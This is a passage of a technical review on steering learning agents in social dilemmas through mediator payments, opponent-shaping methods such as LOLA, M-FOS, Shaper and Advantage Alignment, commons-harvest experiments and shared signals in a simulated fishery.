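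But advice can't make people keep doing something when they would gain by switching. If half of Pigou's drivers follow a recommendation to take the wide road, traffic is optimal as long as they obey. Each of them can save half an hour by ignoring it, and when they start choosing for themselves, the short road fills up again. Advice may work better in the Commons Harvest game, where Guo and colleagues found that an agent got more reward from restraint than from greed when all the others were restrained.

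### Payments that shrink towards zero

Small payments can achieve the same result without requiring anyone to obey instructions temporarily. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) studies a mediator who watches no-regret learners play a game and offers them payments that depend on their actions. The mediator aims to lead the learners to a chosen equilibrium while the average payment per round falls to zero.

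Two hunters can each hunt a stag or a hare. A hare is worth 1/2 to whoever hunts it. A stag is worth 1 to each hunter if both hunt it, but a hunter who tries alone gets nothing. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. The mediator promises anyone who hunts stag a small bonus β, plus compensation of 1 if the other hunter doesn't join in. Stag is now worth 1 + β whatever the other hunter does, while hare is still worth 1/2. Both hunters therefore learn to hunt stag, after which the mediator pays only the bonus.

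The same scheme works with n players whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, if each chooses one action per round. The target action beats every alternative by at least β, so players whose regret is at most R(T) can't choose the alternatives often. A larger bonus leads them to the target faster but costs more. The paper balances the two with

$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{4\,n\,R(T)}{T}}$$

The average payment to each player and the distance from the target are then both at most 2β. If regret grows with the square root of T, this limit shrinks as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds.

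The guarantee can be very slow. For ten players with a regret of √T, getting the limit down to 0.1 takes 256 million rounds, which software agents might play but commuters won't. Zhang and colleagues did not try to tighten the constants in their proofs, and actual learners may move much faster than the limit requires.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed total budget isn't enough, using an example in which two players coordinate on the worse of two equilibria. Because the players may accumulate some regret, they can collect the payments whenever the mediator offers enough to tempt them, then return to the bad equilibrium once the budget is gone. Total spending therefore has to keep growing, although it can grow more slowly than the number of rounds.

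Games with several moves are harder to steer if the mediator sees only what the players did, and not what they would have done in situations that never arose. In a larger version of the stag hunt, the players move one after another, and the game ends as soon as one chooses hare. Players late in the order rarely get a turn, so the mediator can rarely pay them for hunting stag, and each payment has to be large. The paper proves that no fixed limit on the payment per round works for all such games. Steering becomes possible if the limit may grow with the number of rounds, T, but the guaranteed bound shrinks only as T to the power −1/8, so halving it takes 256 times as many rounds. A mediator who watched agents pick apples would have the same problem.

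Payments can fall to zero only because the target is already an equilibrium, where players want to stay once they arrive. The social optimum on Pigou's roads isn't an equilibrium, so to keep half the drivers on the wide road, a mediator would have to pay each of them the equivalent of half an hour on every trip, indefinitely. The payments add up to 1/4 of an hour per unit of traffic, which equals all the time saved. Small payments can lead a group out of a bad equilibrium, but they can't sustain restraint when the selfish choice is a dominant strategy.

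As with payments in general, it is hard to settle whether such payments leave the reward functions unchanged. In Zhang and colleagues' model, a learner's utility in each round is its payoff from the game plus the payment, and its regret includes both. If that counts as changing the reward function, the change becomes very small, because in the long run the agents receive almost exactly the original game's payoffs at the target.

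## One learning-aware agent among ordinary learners

The mediator in the stag hunt steered learners by paying them. An agent that cannot make payments can still influence what others learn, because its behaviour is part of the experience they learn from. Opponent shaping means choosing one's behaviour to influence what others learn, and an agent that does this is called a shaper. The "opponent" can be any other player, including one the shaper wants to cooperate with.

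### Looking one learning step ahead

The approach began with LOLA, a learning rule from *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017). Take two agents whose policies depend on adjustable numbers θ₁ and θ₂, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected total rewards. An ordinary learner climbs the slope of its own value:

$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \delta\,\nabla_1 V_1$$

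Here ∇₁ is the slope with respect to θ₁, and δ is the step size. The learner treats θ₂ as fixed. LOLA assumes that the other agent is about to take a step of the same kind, Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂, and climbs the value it will have after that step, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). For small steps, this adds one term to the update:

$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \delta\,\nabla_1 V_1 + \delta\eta\,(\nabla_2 V_1)^{\top}\,\nabla_1\nabla_2 V_2$$

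∇₂V₁ measures how much the first agent gains when the second changes its behaviour. ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how the first agent's behaviour changes the gradient the second follows. Their product is what the first agent gains by changing that gradient. LOLA has this term because, as *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) explains, it treats the second agent's step as a function of the first agent's policy. An agent that only predicted the other's next step and prepared for it would not have this term.

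LOLA doesn't always favour restraint. Suppose one of the ten users of the fishery follows LOLA and the other nine are gradient learners with a step size of 0.05. Each extra unit of effort by a learner reduces the LOLA user's payoff by an amount equal to the LOLA user's effort. Each extra unit by the LOLA user lowers the slope of every learner's payoff, with respect to that learner's own effort, by 1. Both effects are negative, so their product is positive and the LOLA user fishes more. It settles at an effort of 0.154 and earns 0.013, up from 0.0083 in the Nash equilibrium. Each learner's earnings fall to 0.0072, and total effort rises slightly, from 0.909 to 0.915. The LOLA user has moved part of the way towards the position of the leader who takes half the fishery.

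It does this because it can choose only a single amount of effort. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a memory of one round, an agent can also choose how to respond to the other player. In Wolfe and Plotkin's version, a learner's incentive to cooperate is b × r − c, where r is the other player's reciprocity. If LOLA raises r slightly, the learner's incentive rises by b times that amount, and any cooperation that follows is worth b per unit to LOLA. LOLA's extra term therefore pushes r up.

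Foerster and colleagues tested a learning-aware agent, LOLA, in a game where both players get −1 if they cooperate and −2 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator −3. Two ordinary learners ended near −2 each. Two LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and usually played tit for tat. When one LOLA agent was paired with one ordinary learner, LOLA got −1.28 and the learner −1.54. So a single learning-aware agent made both players better off than two ordinary learners, without changing the other learner's rewards or update rule.

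To do this, LOLA needs the other agent's policy, rewards and learning rule. If it can't read the policy, it can estimate it from the other agent's actions, but it then cooperates less reliably. It also looks only one step ahead and assumes that the other agent is an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant", because a LOLA agent expects to shape others without having to adapt to their attempts to shape it. This can go badly in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses a little. In a version where each driver lost 100 in a crash, two LOLA agents averaged about −86, because each kept going straight to teach the other to swerve.

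### A whole run of learning as one long game

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) reports that Chicken result and proposes a method called M-FOS, which looks much further ahead. M-FOS treats a whole run of the other agent's learning as one long game. Each move is the shaper's choice of policy for the next episode. The agents play that episode, and the other agent learns from it before the shaper chooses again. The shaper's score is its total reward over the run, so it can accept less reward early on to teach the other agent behavior that earns the shaper more later.

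The shaper learns the long game by trial and error, playing it many times against fresh learners. It therefore doesn't need to know the other's rewards or have a formula for how it learns, although in the simplest games it does see the other's current policy. Lu and colleagues ran a tournament with the same prisoner's dilemma payoffs:

| First player | Second player | First earns | Second earns | Total |
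|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | Ordinary learner | −1.98 | −1.98 | −3.96 |
| LOLA | Ordinary learner | −1.30 | −1.52 | −2.82 |
| M-FOS | Ordinary learner | −0.51 | −2.14 | −2.65 |
| M-FOS | LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 | −2.82 |
| M-FOS | M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 | −2.02 |

Of all the partners in the table, M-FOS produces the highest combined total with an ordinary learner, but the learner itself earns the least. It gets less than the −2 it could guarantee by always defecting. M-FOS plays tit for tat until the learner cooperates, then alternates between plain defection and a policy close to extortion. The learner changes its policy in steps too small to keep up.

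A faster learner is harder to exploit, but it can still be exploited. When the other player could see M-FOS's next policy and compute its best response, M-FOS still earned −0.71, this time with a strategy very close to the extortion Press and Dyson described.

M-FOS exploits other learners because doing so raises its reward, so changing the reward changes its behavior. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, an M-FOS agent rewarded for the average payoff of all players led every opponent in the test to full cooperation. This approach changes only the M-FOS agent's reward function. A public body that wanted to protect a commons could deploy such an agent, but a company that wanted profit would have no reason to.

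*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) introduces Shaper, a simpler successor to M-FOS. M-FOS uses one network to play and another to track the other agent's progress, while Shaper uses a single network for both. The network uses its memory of the current episode to reward or punish recent actions, and its memory of earlier episodes to track how the others are learning. Its memory resets only at the end of a trial, which is one complete run of the others' learning.

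Results with two players show that shaping can exploit the other player or benefit it, depending on the game. In the Coin Game, a player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Shaper scored 4.63 per episode and its partner scored −3.35. In a grid-world version of the prisoner's dilemma, Shaper scored 22.4 and its partner 21.5, while ordinary learners in the same game scored between 5.6 and 7.

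### One shaper and two to four learners

Most commons have more than two users. In *Leading the Pack*, Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023) extended LOLA and Shaper to groups of three to five agents. Their main experiment, in which one shaper played with two to four ordinary learners, is the most direct early test of one clever agent in a group.

In each round, every player either cooperates or defects. An episode lasts 100 rounds, and a trial lasts 1,000 episodes. The ordinary learners are neural networks that update with PPO after every episode. Shaper's parameters stay fixed during a trial, so it adapts only through its memory. Between trials, an evolutionary method tests 100 variants of Shaper and builds the next generation from the most successful.

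The four games differ in how many players have to cooperate:

- **Prisoner's dilemma:** Defecting always earns a player 1 point more than cooperating, and each of the others who cooperates adds 2 points to its payoff.
- **Snowdrift:** One player who shovels is enough to clear the road for everyone, and the players who shovel share the cost.
- **Stag hunt:** About half the players have to join the hunt for it to succeed. Everyone shares the meat, but only the hunters pay the cost.
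- **Tragedy of the commons:** If enough players cooperate, everyone gets a benefit of 5. Each cooperator pays a cost of 3 whether or not the group succeeds.

The commons game needs two cooperators in a group of three, and three in a group of four or five. With five players, the payoffs are:

| How many of the other four cooperate | Cooperating earns | Defecting earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | −3 | 0 |
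| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 or 4 | 2 | 5 |

Defection is not dominant in this game. If exactly two others cooperate, a player is pivotal, meaning its choice decides whether the group succeeds, and it gains 2 by cooperating. Exactly three cooperators is therefore an equilibrium, because each of them is pivotal and neither of the other two would gain by joining. It is also the social optimum, since a fourth cooperator would lose 3 and add nothing. Universal defection is also an equilibrium. Unlike the fishery, this commons has a good outcome in which no player gains by changing its choice, and the difficulty is reaching that outcome and deciding which three players cooperate.

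### Why larger groups are harder to save

In small groups, one shaper usually raised total welfare above what ordinary learners reached by themselves. This advantage shrank as the groups grew and disappeared in the larger ones. The Shaper method had particular trouble in the stag hunt and the commons game, where the group succeeds only if many players cooperate. According to the paper's abstract, the improvement came from model-based methods such as LOLA, but its discussion and figures show that the model-free Shaper did better in most games.

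The commons game was harder with four players than with five, so group size alone doesn't explain the results. Souly and colleagues point out that both versions need three cooperators. If every player flips a coin to decide whether to cooperate, the chance of getting at least three cooperators is 5/16, or 31%, with four players and 16/32, or 50%, with five. Learners that explore at random therefore discover the benefit of cooperating more often in the larger group.

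Learners that discover the benefit still need a reason to contribute to it. Cooperating always lowers a player's payoff by 3 and raises it by 5 when the player is pivotal, so it is worthwhile only if the player is pivotal more than 60% of the time. If all players cooperate equally often and choose independently, no player is pivotal that often. The chance is at most 50% with three players, 44% with four and 37.5% with five. Learners that behave alike therefore drift towards defection, even though a good equilibrium exists.

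A shaper can change this by behaving differently from the rest. The simplest cases are a shaper that always cooperates and one that always defects. The last two columns assume that the learners still behave alike:

| Players | Cooperators needed | A learner gains by cooperating if the shaper always cooperates | A learner gains by cooperating if the shaper always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | When the other learner cooperates less than 40% of the time | When the other learner cooperates more than 60% of the time |
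| 4 | 3 | Never | When the other two each cooperate more than 77% of the time |
| 5 | 3 | Never | Never |

With three players, the 2017 claim fails even if the clever agent simply always cooperates. The two learners then can't both settle on defection, because either would gain by switching to cooperation. The clever agent also benefits, earning 2 instead of 0. With four or five players, a committed cooperator needs two learners to join it, and no learner has a reason to cooperate until another already does.

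A selfish shaper would rather defect, which earns it 5 if the others cooperate. But it first has to lead them to cooperate often enough, and the table shows how quickly this becomes harder when the group needs several cooperators at once. These figures aren't strict limits, because the real Shaper can also respond to what the learners do, and the learners can end up in different roles.

Larger groups weaken reciprocity in the prisoner's dilemma, as they did in the public goods game. If the shaper plays proportional tit for tat, a learner that gives up a payoff of 1 to cooperate gets back 2/(n − 1), so it breaks even with three players and has a net loss with four or five.

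### Who pays for the higher total

Shaper exploited its partners in all the three-player games. Across all group sizes, it earned either about as much as the learners or far more, and the gap was especially large in the prisoner's dilemma and Snowdrift. Its success was less consistent in larger groups. Where it couldn't exploit the others, it sometimes cooperated for a lower reward to avoid a bad outcome for everyone.

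Exploitation can raise the group's total because even a badly exploited cooperator produces benefits for everyone else. The prisoner's dilemma with three players shows how. Set the payoff of a player who cooperates alone to 0:

| Who cooperates | Shaper | Learner A | Learner B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Learner A | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Both learners | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
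| Everyone | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

If the shaper gets only learner A to cooperate, the total doubles, but A ends up with less than before. If it gets both learners to cooperate, everyone is better off than when nobody cooperated, but the shaper earns more than twice as much as either learner. If the shaper cooperated too, it would lose 1, but the total would rise by another 3. A higher total therefore means the group has escaped the worst outcome, but some members may not have gained.

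In the commons game, the total payoff is highest when some players free-ride. With four players, it is 11 if three cooperate but only 8 if all four do. A shaper that makes itself the one free rider gets the group to the social optimum and earns 5, while the others earn 2 each, which they still prefer to earning nothing.

Language models can be exploited in the same way. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), shapers exploited their partners in three competitive games, including the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken. In these two games, shapers reduced their own cooperation sooner when the partner started out more cooperative. But in the stag hunt and a cooperative version of the prisoner's dilemma, shapers helped the players coordinate and raised the group's total reward.

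People often refuse to be extorted, but the Cooperative AI Foundation notes that the learners M-FOS exploited did not refuse. Learners that did might get better terms from a shaper, or end up in damaging conflicts with it, as the LOLA agents did in Chicken.

### Several shapers together

Souly and colleagues found that the effect of adding more shapers depends on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, total welfare was highest when about a third of the players were shapers. Each additional shaper leaves one fewer learner to cooperate, and once shapers were in the majority, they exploited the few remaining learners so heavily that welfare fell.

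In Snowdrift, by contrast, more shapers improved the outcome. The road needs only one person to shovel, and several shapers were better at getting the same learner to do it. In the commons game and the stag hunt, two shapers succeeded in a group of three, with one cooperating and the other defecting. Shapers failed to coordinate in larger groups or when there were more of them.

These shapers had an advantage that agents from different owners would lack. The evolutionary method trained each group of shapers together, kept the most successful groups and never mixed members between them, so the shapers had long practice with the same partners. They resemble an alliance more than a set of independent agents, which makes their failure in larger groups more discouraging.

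### What a shaper has to know in advance

Shaper needs less information than LOLA during play, but it gets much of its skill from training beforehand. One trial in these experiments takes 100,000 rounds, and each generation tests 100 variants of Shaper, so a single generation uses at least 10 million rounds. Training continues for as many generations as necessary. The learners start afresh in every trial, so Shaper can make any number of mistakes during training without a lasting effect on them.

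An agent in a real fishery would have only one run, and a mistake could destroy the stock. It would have to train in simulation, with simulated learners that might not resemble the real ones. Souly and colleagues tested Shaper with learners it had not encountered before, but these were still PPO learners. The results may not hold for other kinds of learners, since deep Q-learners and PPO learners with the same rewards ended up with very different outcomes in the apple game. Also, none of the four games has a stock that can run out.

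### Whether newer methods cope with larger groups

Recent work has reduced the information a shaper needs. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DUOS, a neural network trained to act as an agent's update rule. It uses only the agent's own payoffs and what happened in each match, not the other agent's policy or rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma, DUOS and an ordinary learner both began by cooperating about half the time. By the end, the learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%.

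The payoffs were 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a lone defector and 0 for the other player. At those frequencies, the pair gets about 5 per round in total, compared with 2 for mutual defection. But the learner gets at most 0.63, less than the 1 it would get if both always defected.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether DUOS was shaping the learner or just playing a good strategy. They took DUOS's final policy and used it unchanged from the first match. The learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so its earlier cooperation had come from the way DUOS changed its behaviour over time. When DUOS played against a copy of itself, the two reached almost complete cooperation.

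All of those tests had two players. In the Coin Game, DUOS learned an update rule almost the same as an ordinary learner's, so it did not shape the other player's learning. Lee and colleagues left larger social dilemmas such as Harvest to future work.

A study with up to ten agents looks more encouraging. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation in which companies can spend part of their capital on reducing climate risk and investors choose which companies to fund. Each company bears the whole cost of its own spending, while all the companies share the benefit. The researchers made this spending 70 times as effective as in the original simulation, because at the original setting even strong incentives to invest in greener companies had made little difference to the outcome.

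Agents trained with Advantage Alignment, a newer form of opponent shaping, kept the group's final wealth high as their number rose to ten, but PPO agents rewarded for the group's total stopped finding good outcomes once there were more than four of them. In the standard setting of five companies and three investors, the Advantage Alignment agents also ended up wealthier than selfish PPO agents while spending less on reducing climate risk.

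But every agent in these groups was a shaper. All the companies shared one set of network parameters, all the investors shared another, and the companies and investors trained together. The result shows that shaping can work in a group of ten if everyone uses it, but not what one shaper could do among nine ordinary learners. Duque and colleagues also argue that errors in the agents' value estimates early in training make Advantage Alignment behave somewhat like learning from a shared reward. Some of the cooperation may therefore come from these errors.

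A limited search found no tests from 2025 or 2026 that place a single shaper among three or more ordinary learners. The best evidence on what one learning-aware agent can do therefore remains the decline that Souly and colleagues saw as group size increased, and they tested groups of no more than five.

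## Learning-aware agents in the Commons Harvest game

Commons Harvest Open is a seven-agent game in Melting Pot, a collection of more than 50 games for learning agents. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes the collection in detail. Unlike the games in Souly and colleagues' experiments, Commons Harvest Open has a stock that can run out. Its rewards are the same as in the 2017 apple game, and agents can zap each other out of play with a similar beam.

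*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) describes a map with four large apple patches and two small ones. Guo and colleagues point out that the only walls are around the edge of the map, so agents have no doorways to guard.

An eaten apple has a 0.025 chance per step of growing back if at least three apples remain within two squares of it, 0.005 if two remain, and 0.001 if one remains. A patch with no apples left stays empty. When a patch's last apple has ten empty spots around it, a new apple grows about every hundred steps in this version, compared with about every ten in the 2017 game.

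Each agent sees one row of squares behind it, five columns to either side and nine rows ahead, which is less than half as far as the 2017 agents could see ahead. It receives this view as a picture of 88 by 88 coloured pixels, so it must also learn what apples and rivals look like.

### How Advantage Alignment works

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) trains agents for this game with a simpler form of opponent shaping. Its method, Advantage Alignment, only multiplies quantities that many learning agents already estimate, instead of simulating the other agent's next learning step and calculating how to influence it, as LOLA does. This makes it practical in larger games, and *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to language models.

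The advantage of an action is how much better it is than what the agent expected to get. Let V(s) be the total future reward an agent expects in situation s, and Q(s, a, b) what it expects once it has chosen action a and the other agent has chosen b. The advantage is then

$$A(s,a,b) = Q(s,a,b) - V(s)$$

An ordinary policy-gradient learner makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely. Advantage Alignment does the same with a modified advantage. For agent 1 at step t, with agent 2 as the other player, it is

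$$A^{*}_t = A^1_t + \beta\gamma\left(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k\right)A^2_t$$

The first term is the agent's own advantage. The brackets contain the sum of the agent's advantages from earlier steps, which is positive if the interaction has gone better for the agent than expected. The last factor is the other agent's advantage at the current step. The constant β sets the weight of the extra term, and γ is the discount factor.

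The product of an earlier advantage and a later one comes from the way the other agent learns. Suppose the other agent's action at step k helped agent 1. Agent 1 benefits if the other agent takes that action more often, which it will if it gets more reward afterwards. Agent 1 can therefore reinforce the action by choosing later actions that are good for the other agent. If the action at step k hurt agent 1, the same reasoning favours later actions that are bad for the other agent.

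| How the interaction has gone for the agent | Actions that help the other agent | Actions that hurt the other agent |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | More likely | Less likely |
| Worse than expected | Less likely | More likely |

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained this way learned something close to tit for tat.

With more than two players, the last factor becomes the sum of all the others' advantages. Suppose βγ is 1, and an agent could gain 0.5 by eating the last apple in a patch, while each of the six others would lose 0.1. If the agent's past advantages add up to 1, the modified advantage is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, and the agent learns to leave the apple. If they add up to −1, it is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, and eating the apple is reinforced more strongly than it would be for a selfish learner.

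The formula's extra term does not distinguish between the other agents. When one rival has taken an agent's apples, the term favours hurting the other five as much as hurting the one responsible. A learner that overharvests therefore bears only part of the response, much as reciprocity in the public goods game weakened with group size.

### Two assumptions and a theorem

Duque and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that each of the other agents learns to maximise its own expected reward and chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's value to that agent. Under this rule, agents favour higher-valued actions, and more strongly when β is larger. The deep Q-learners of 2017 fit the rule only loosely, since they took their highest-rated action nine times out of ten even when another was rated almost as high.

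The rule also requires an estimate of the other agents' advantages, which the published algorithm computes from their actual rewards. A single agent placed among agents it doesn't control would have to infer those rewards. That should be possible when the rewards are apples eaten in plain view, but it would be harder in most markets.

Duque and colleagues prove that Advantage Alignment preserves Nash equilibria. In an equilibrium, every action a player uses is worth the same to it, because otherwise it would drop the worse ones. All the advantages are then zero, so both terms of the formula are zero and the agents' policies don't change.

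Bad equilibria persist too. If two players always defect in the prisoner's dilemma, neither gains by changing alone, and the rule adds no incentive to change. The rule can affect which equilibrium the agents reach only while they are still learning. The proof also seems incomplete for equilibria in which players randomise. One player's choice can still help or hurt another there, so the extra term need not vanish for agents that remember earlier rounds.

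### Five copies and two greedy bots

For Commons Harvest, Duque and colleagues trained a single neural network that played five of the seven agents, while earlier versions of it played the other two. The paper gives the length of the network's memory as 30 steps in one place and 15 in another. Either is short compared with the time a nearly empty patch needs to recover.

The test used two Melting Pot scenarios, in which five copies of the finished agent shared the map with two bots that Agapiou and colleagues had trained to harvest without restraint. The bots are quick to zap others in one scenario and never zap in the other. The score is the average return of the five copies, scaled so that an agent acting at random gets 0 and a selfish agent trained for a billion steps on the test scenario gets 1. The selfish agent's return is only a rough upper bound, so scores can exceed 1.

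| Training method | With bots that zap | With bots that never zap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage Alignment | 1.78 | 1.48 | 1.63 |
| PPO | 1.15 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| PPO on summed rewards | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.39 |

None of the other methods in the comparison averaged more than 0.94 either.

The score of 1.63 comes from the best of ten training runs, which Duque and colleagues evaluated 100 times. This follows the rules of an earlier Melting Pot contest, but it omits the other nine scores, and the appendix doesn't give the spread between runs for this game. If the scores followed a normal distribution, the best of ten would typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. Picking the best run could then explain the whole lead over PPO only if the standard deviation were around 0.45. That would be a large spread, but we can't rule it out from the published numbers. The 100 evaluations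 don't help because they all test the same network, so they don't measure how reliably the method produces one that plays this well.

The low score for summed rewards, 0.39, may reflect one particular PPO set-up, since Agapiou and colleagues found that sharing rewards during training helped on this map. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, it raised returns about sixfold when all the agents had learned that way. The score may also reflect the greedy bots, since agents that care about everyone's reward are easy to exploit. When Duque and colleagues paired agents trained on summed rewards with selfish PPO agents in a bargaining game, the first kind kept cooperating and the selfish agents took advantage of them.

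### The winning agents guarded their apples

The weight β had a large effect on what the agents learned:

- At 0.5, most runs produced agents that ate apples as fast as they could.
- At 1, agents guarded a patch, zapped anyone who approached it and ate from it with moderate restraint. This policy had the best test score.
- At 2, most runs produced agents that moved around the map on fixed paths and ate only some of the apples in each patch. This policy earned the group the most when every agent followed it, but did badly in the test because greedy agents could exploit it.

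The best way to deal with two greedy bots was again to hold a territory, as it had been for the one armed agent in 2017. The five agents did this without walls or sole use of the beam, but in the recorded test episode only two patches lasted longer than they did with the PPO agents. The policy that came closest to preserving the whole commons worked only when no player was greedy.

The test provides evidence about groups in which most agents follow the new rule. Five of the seven agents did so and had trained together, so each had four partners that behaved exactly as it did. A single agent following the rule among six ordinary learners would face six potential overharvesters instead of two.

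It also isn't a test of shaping, because the bots had finished learning before the test began. The five agents could only keep the bots away from the apples, not change how they harvested. Duque and colleagues' two-player tests have the same limitation, because both agents in each pair have finished learning. These tests show that Advantage Alignment can produce an agent that cooperates with others of its kind and resists exploitation. Those qualities are useful, but an agent can have both without changing what other agents learn.

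Melting Pot contains a scenario closer to the question. Two trained agents each start inside a room with a single entrance, while five greedy bots that never zap roam outside. Duque and colleagues did not report results for this scenario. A better experiment would put one Advantage Alignment agent among six PPO agents and let all seven keep learning.

### A simulated economy under climate risk

The 2026 study of companies and investors, in which Duque and colleagues applied Advantage Alignment to a simulated economy, also works out when such a group faces a dilemma at all. Over 100 simulated years, extreme heat, heavy rain and drought can each strike and destroy part of the companies' capital. The chance of each kind of event in year t is

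$$P_t = P_0 + \frac{\mu t}{1+\lambda U_t}$$

P₀ is the initial risk, μ sets how fast the risk grows, and U is the amount that all companies together have spent on reducing it. The effectiveness of spending, λ, determines whether there is a dilemma:

- If λ is very low, spending costs more than it saves, even for the group as a whole.
- If λ is very high, a company gains enough from its own spending that a selfish one will pay.
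- In between, there are values at which spending would benefit the group but no company gains by paying for it.

The proof assumes that investors never move their money, that each investor backs one company, and that no company has spent anything before. It shows that such a middle range exists, but not where it lies in the full simulation.

The original settings appear to lie outside it. Under those settings, companies that cooperated, which the simulation's designers had defined as spending 0.5% of their capital each year, ended up poorer as a group than selfish PPO agents, with a total wealth of about 3,500 compared with about 4,000. Duque and colleagues settled on multiplying λ by 70, and also tried 50 and 100. With one company and one investor, where private and common interests coincide, spending rose sharply at a factor of about 30.

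At 70, the Advantage Alignment groups ended up richer than even the PPO groups whose investors were strongly rewarded for backing greener companies. They also reached the same final climate risk with the lowest spending. They spent only when the risk peaked, shared the cost, and kept capital spread fairly evenly across companies. The selfish PPO agents spent erratically throughout, and wealth gradually concentrated in a few companies.

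The selfish agents spent more than the agents that did best, which is odd because selfish agents in a tragedy of the commons should spend too little. Much of the gain must therefore have come from better timing and coordination. This makes the result weaker evidence of overcoming selfishness than the proof of a dilemma would suggest.

The training set-ups also differed, because Duque and colleagues used shared networks only for Advantage Alignment. Sharing made Advantage Alignment more stable but made PPO worse. Agents that share a network change their behaviour together, which helps them coordinate in a way that companies with different owners couldn't rely on.

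### Is a new update rule a new objective?

Advantage Alignment does not change any agent's reward function, but it includes the other agents' advantages in the update rule. Wolfe and Plotkin's example of learners that follow the group's average payoff showed that an update rule can give agents a new objective even when their reward functions stay the same.

An agent that always added the others' advantages to its own with a fixed weight of 1 would learn exactly as if its reward were the group's total. In Advantage Alignment, the weight depends on the agent's own history and can be positive or negative. With accurate value estimates, the weight averages zero, so the agent has no fixed preference for helping or hurting the others.

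If both players in a prisoner's dilemma were defecting, an agent trained on summed rewards would start cooperating, because this would help the other player more than it would hurt the agent. An Advantage Alignment agent would keep defecting, as the theorem about equilibria implies, because it would gain nothing for itself by switching. The two also differ when they meet a partner that always takes as much as it can. In the bargaining game, Advantage Alignment agents stopped cooperating with such a partner. In both situations, the rule seems to make agents pursue their old objective with more foresight.

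In practice, errors in early value estimates make this distinction less clear. The estimates lag behind the agents' improving behaviour, so results tend to be better than expected and the average weight is positive. If this average, multiplied by βγ, reached 1, the steady part of the extra term would be the same as training on summed rewards. With the settings of the investment study (β = 0.2 and γ = 0.9), the average would have to reach about 5.6. Duque and colleagues don't report this average, so we don't know how much of the cooperation came from this temporary change of objective.

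The choice of β raises a similar doubt. In the derivation, β is a property of the other agents, describing how sharply they respond to their own interests. In Commons Harvest, the researchers varied β and got greedy agents, guards or generous agents. A setting that turns a greedy agent into a generous one works much like a term in that agent's reward function.

The answer matters little for a single clever agent, which can adopt any update rule, or even a new objective, without changing anyone else's utility function. It matters for the results above because five of the seven agents followed the new rule in one study and all of them did in the other. Somebody had to install the rule in each of those agents, and an owner who could do that to most of the agents in a commons could probably also have rewritten their rewards.

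## Shared signals and reputation scores

Changing what other people's agents can see takes much less power than changing how they learn. A harbourmaster can hang up a clock or publish each boat's record without changing any agent's reward function or update rule. Two research teams tested similar measures with independent learners. A shared clock often helped a great deal, while reputation scores did almost nothing.

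### A fishery with a clock

In *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, Danassis, Erden and Faltings built a fishery for groups of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 agents. On each step, every agent picks an effort between 0 and 1. Let s be the stock, E the total effort, and S the size at which an unfished stock settles. The group then catches

$$H = \frac{s\,E}{2S}$$

or the whole stock if that is smaller, and each agent's share of the catch matches its share of the effort. The fish that remain, x = s − H, grow by the next step to

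$$x\,e^{\,r(1-x/S)}$$

The growth rate r is 1 in the main experiments. At this rate, a very small stock multiplies by about 2.7 per step, so the fish survive as long as the agents leave more than 37% of them each step.

The researchers controlled scarcity with a multiplier M. At this growth rate, M is also the highest steady average effort the stock can withstand. At M = 0.5, the agents must average less than half of full effort to keep the stock from collapsing, and above M = 1, even full effort can't wipe out the fish.

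Each agent sees only its own last effort, its own last catch and the signal. It can't see the stock or the other agents, or know how many agents there are. The signal repeatedly counts from 1 to G, so it carries no information about the fish. In most runs G equals the number of agents. The control groups see a constant instead. Each agent is a separate PPO learner that maximises its own catch, and an episode lasts 500 steps unless the fish run out first.

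The table shows some of the results, averaged over eight runs. The last column, which is not from the paper, shows roughly what the group could catch in 500 steps if every agent kept to the best steady effort.

| Agents | M | Steps survived, without → with signal | Total catch, without → with signal | Best steady catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 500 → 500 | 122 → 112 | 130 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 11 → 491 | 5 → 160 | 420 |
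| 16 | 0.6 | 500 → 496 | 176 → 158 | 1,250 |
| 32 | 0.9 | 275 → 500 | 166 → 637 | 3,760 |
| 64 | 0.8 | 22 → 67 | 62 → 80 | 6,690 |
| 64 | 1.0 | 500 → 500 | 297 → 5,351 | 8,360 |
| 64 | 1.2 | 500 → 500 | 8,368 → 9,901 | 10,030 |

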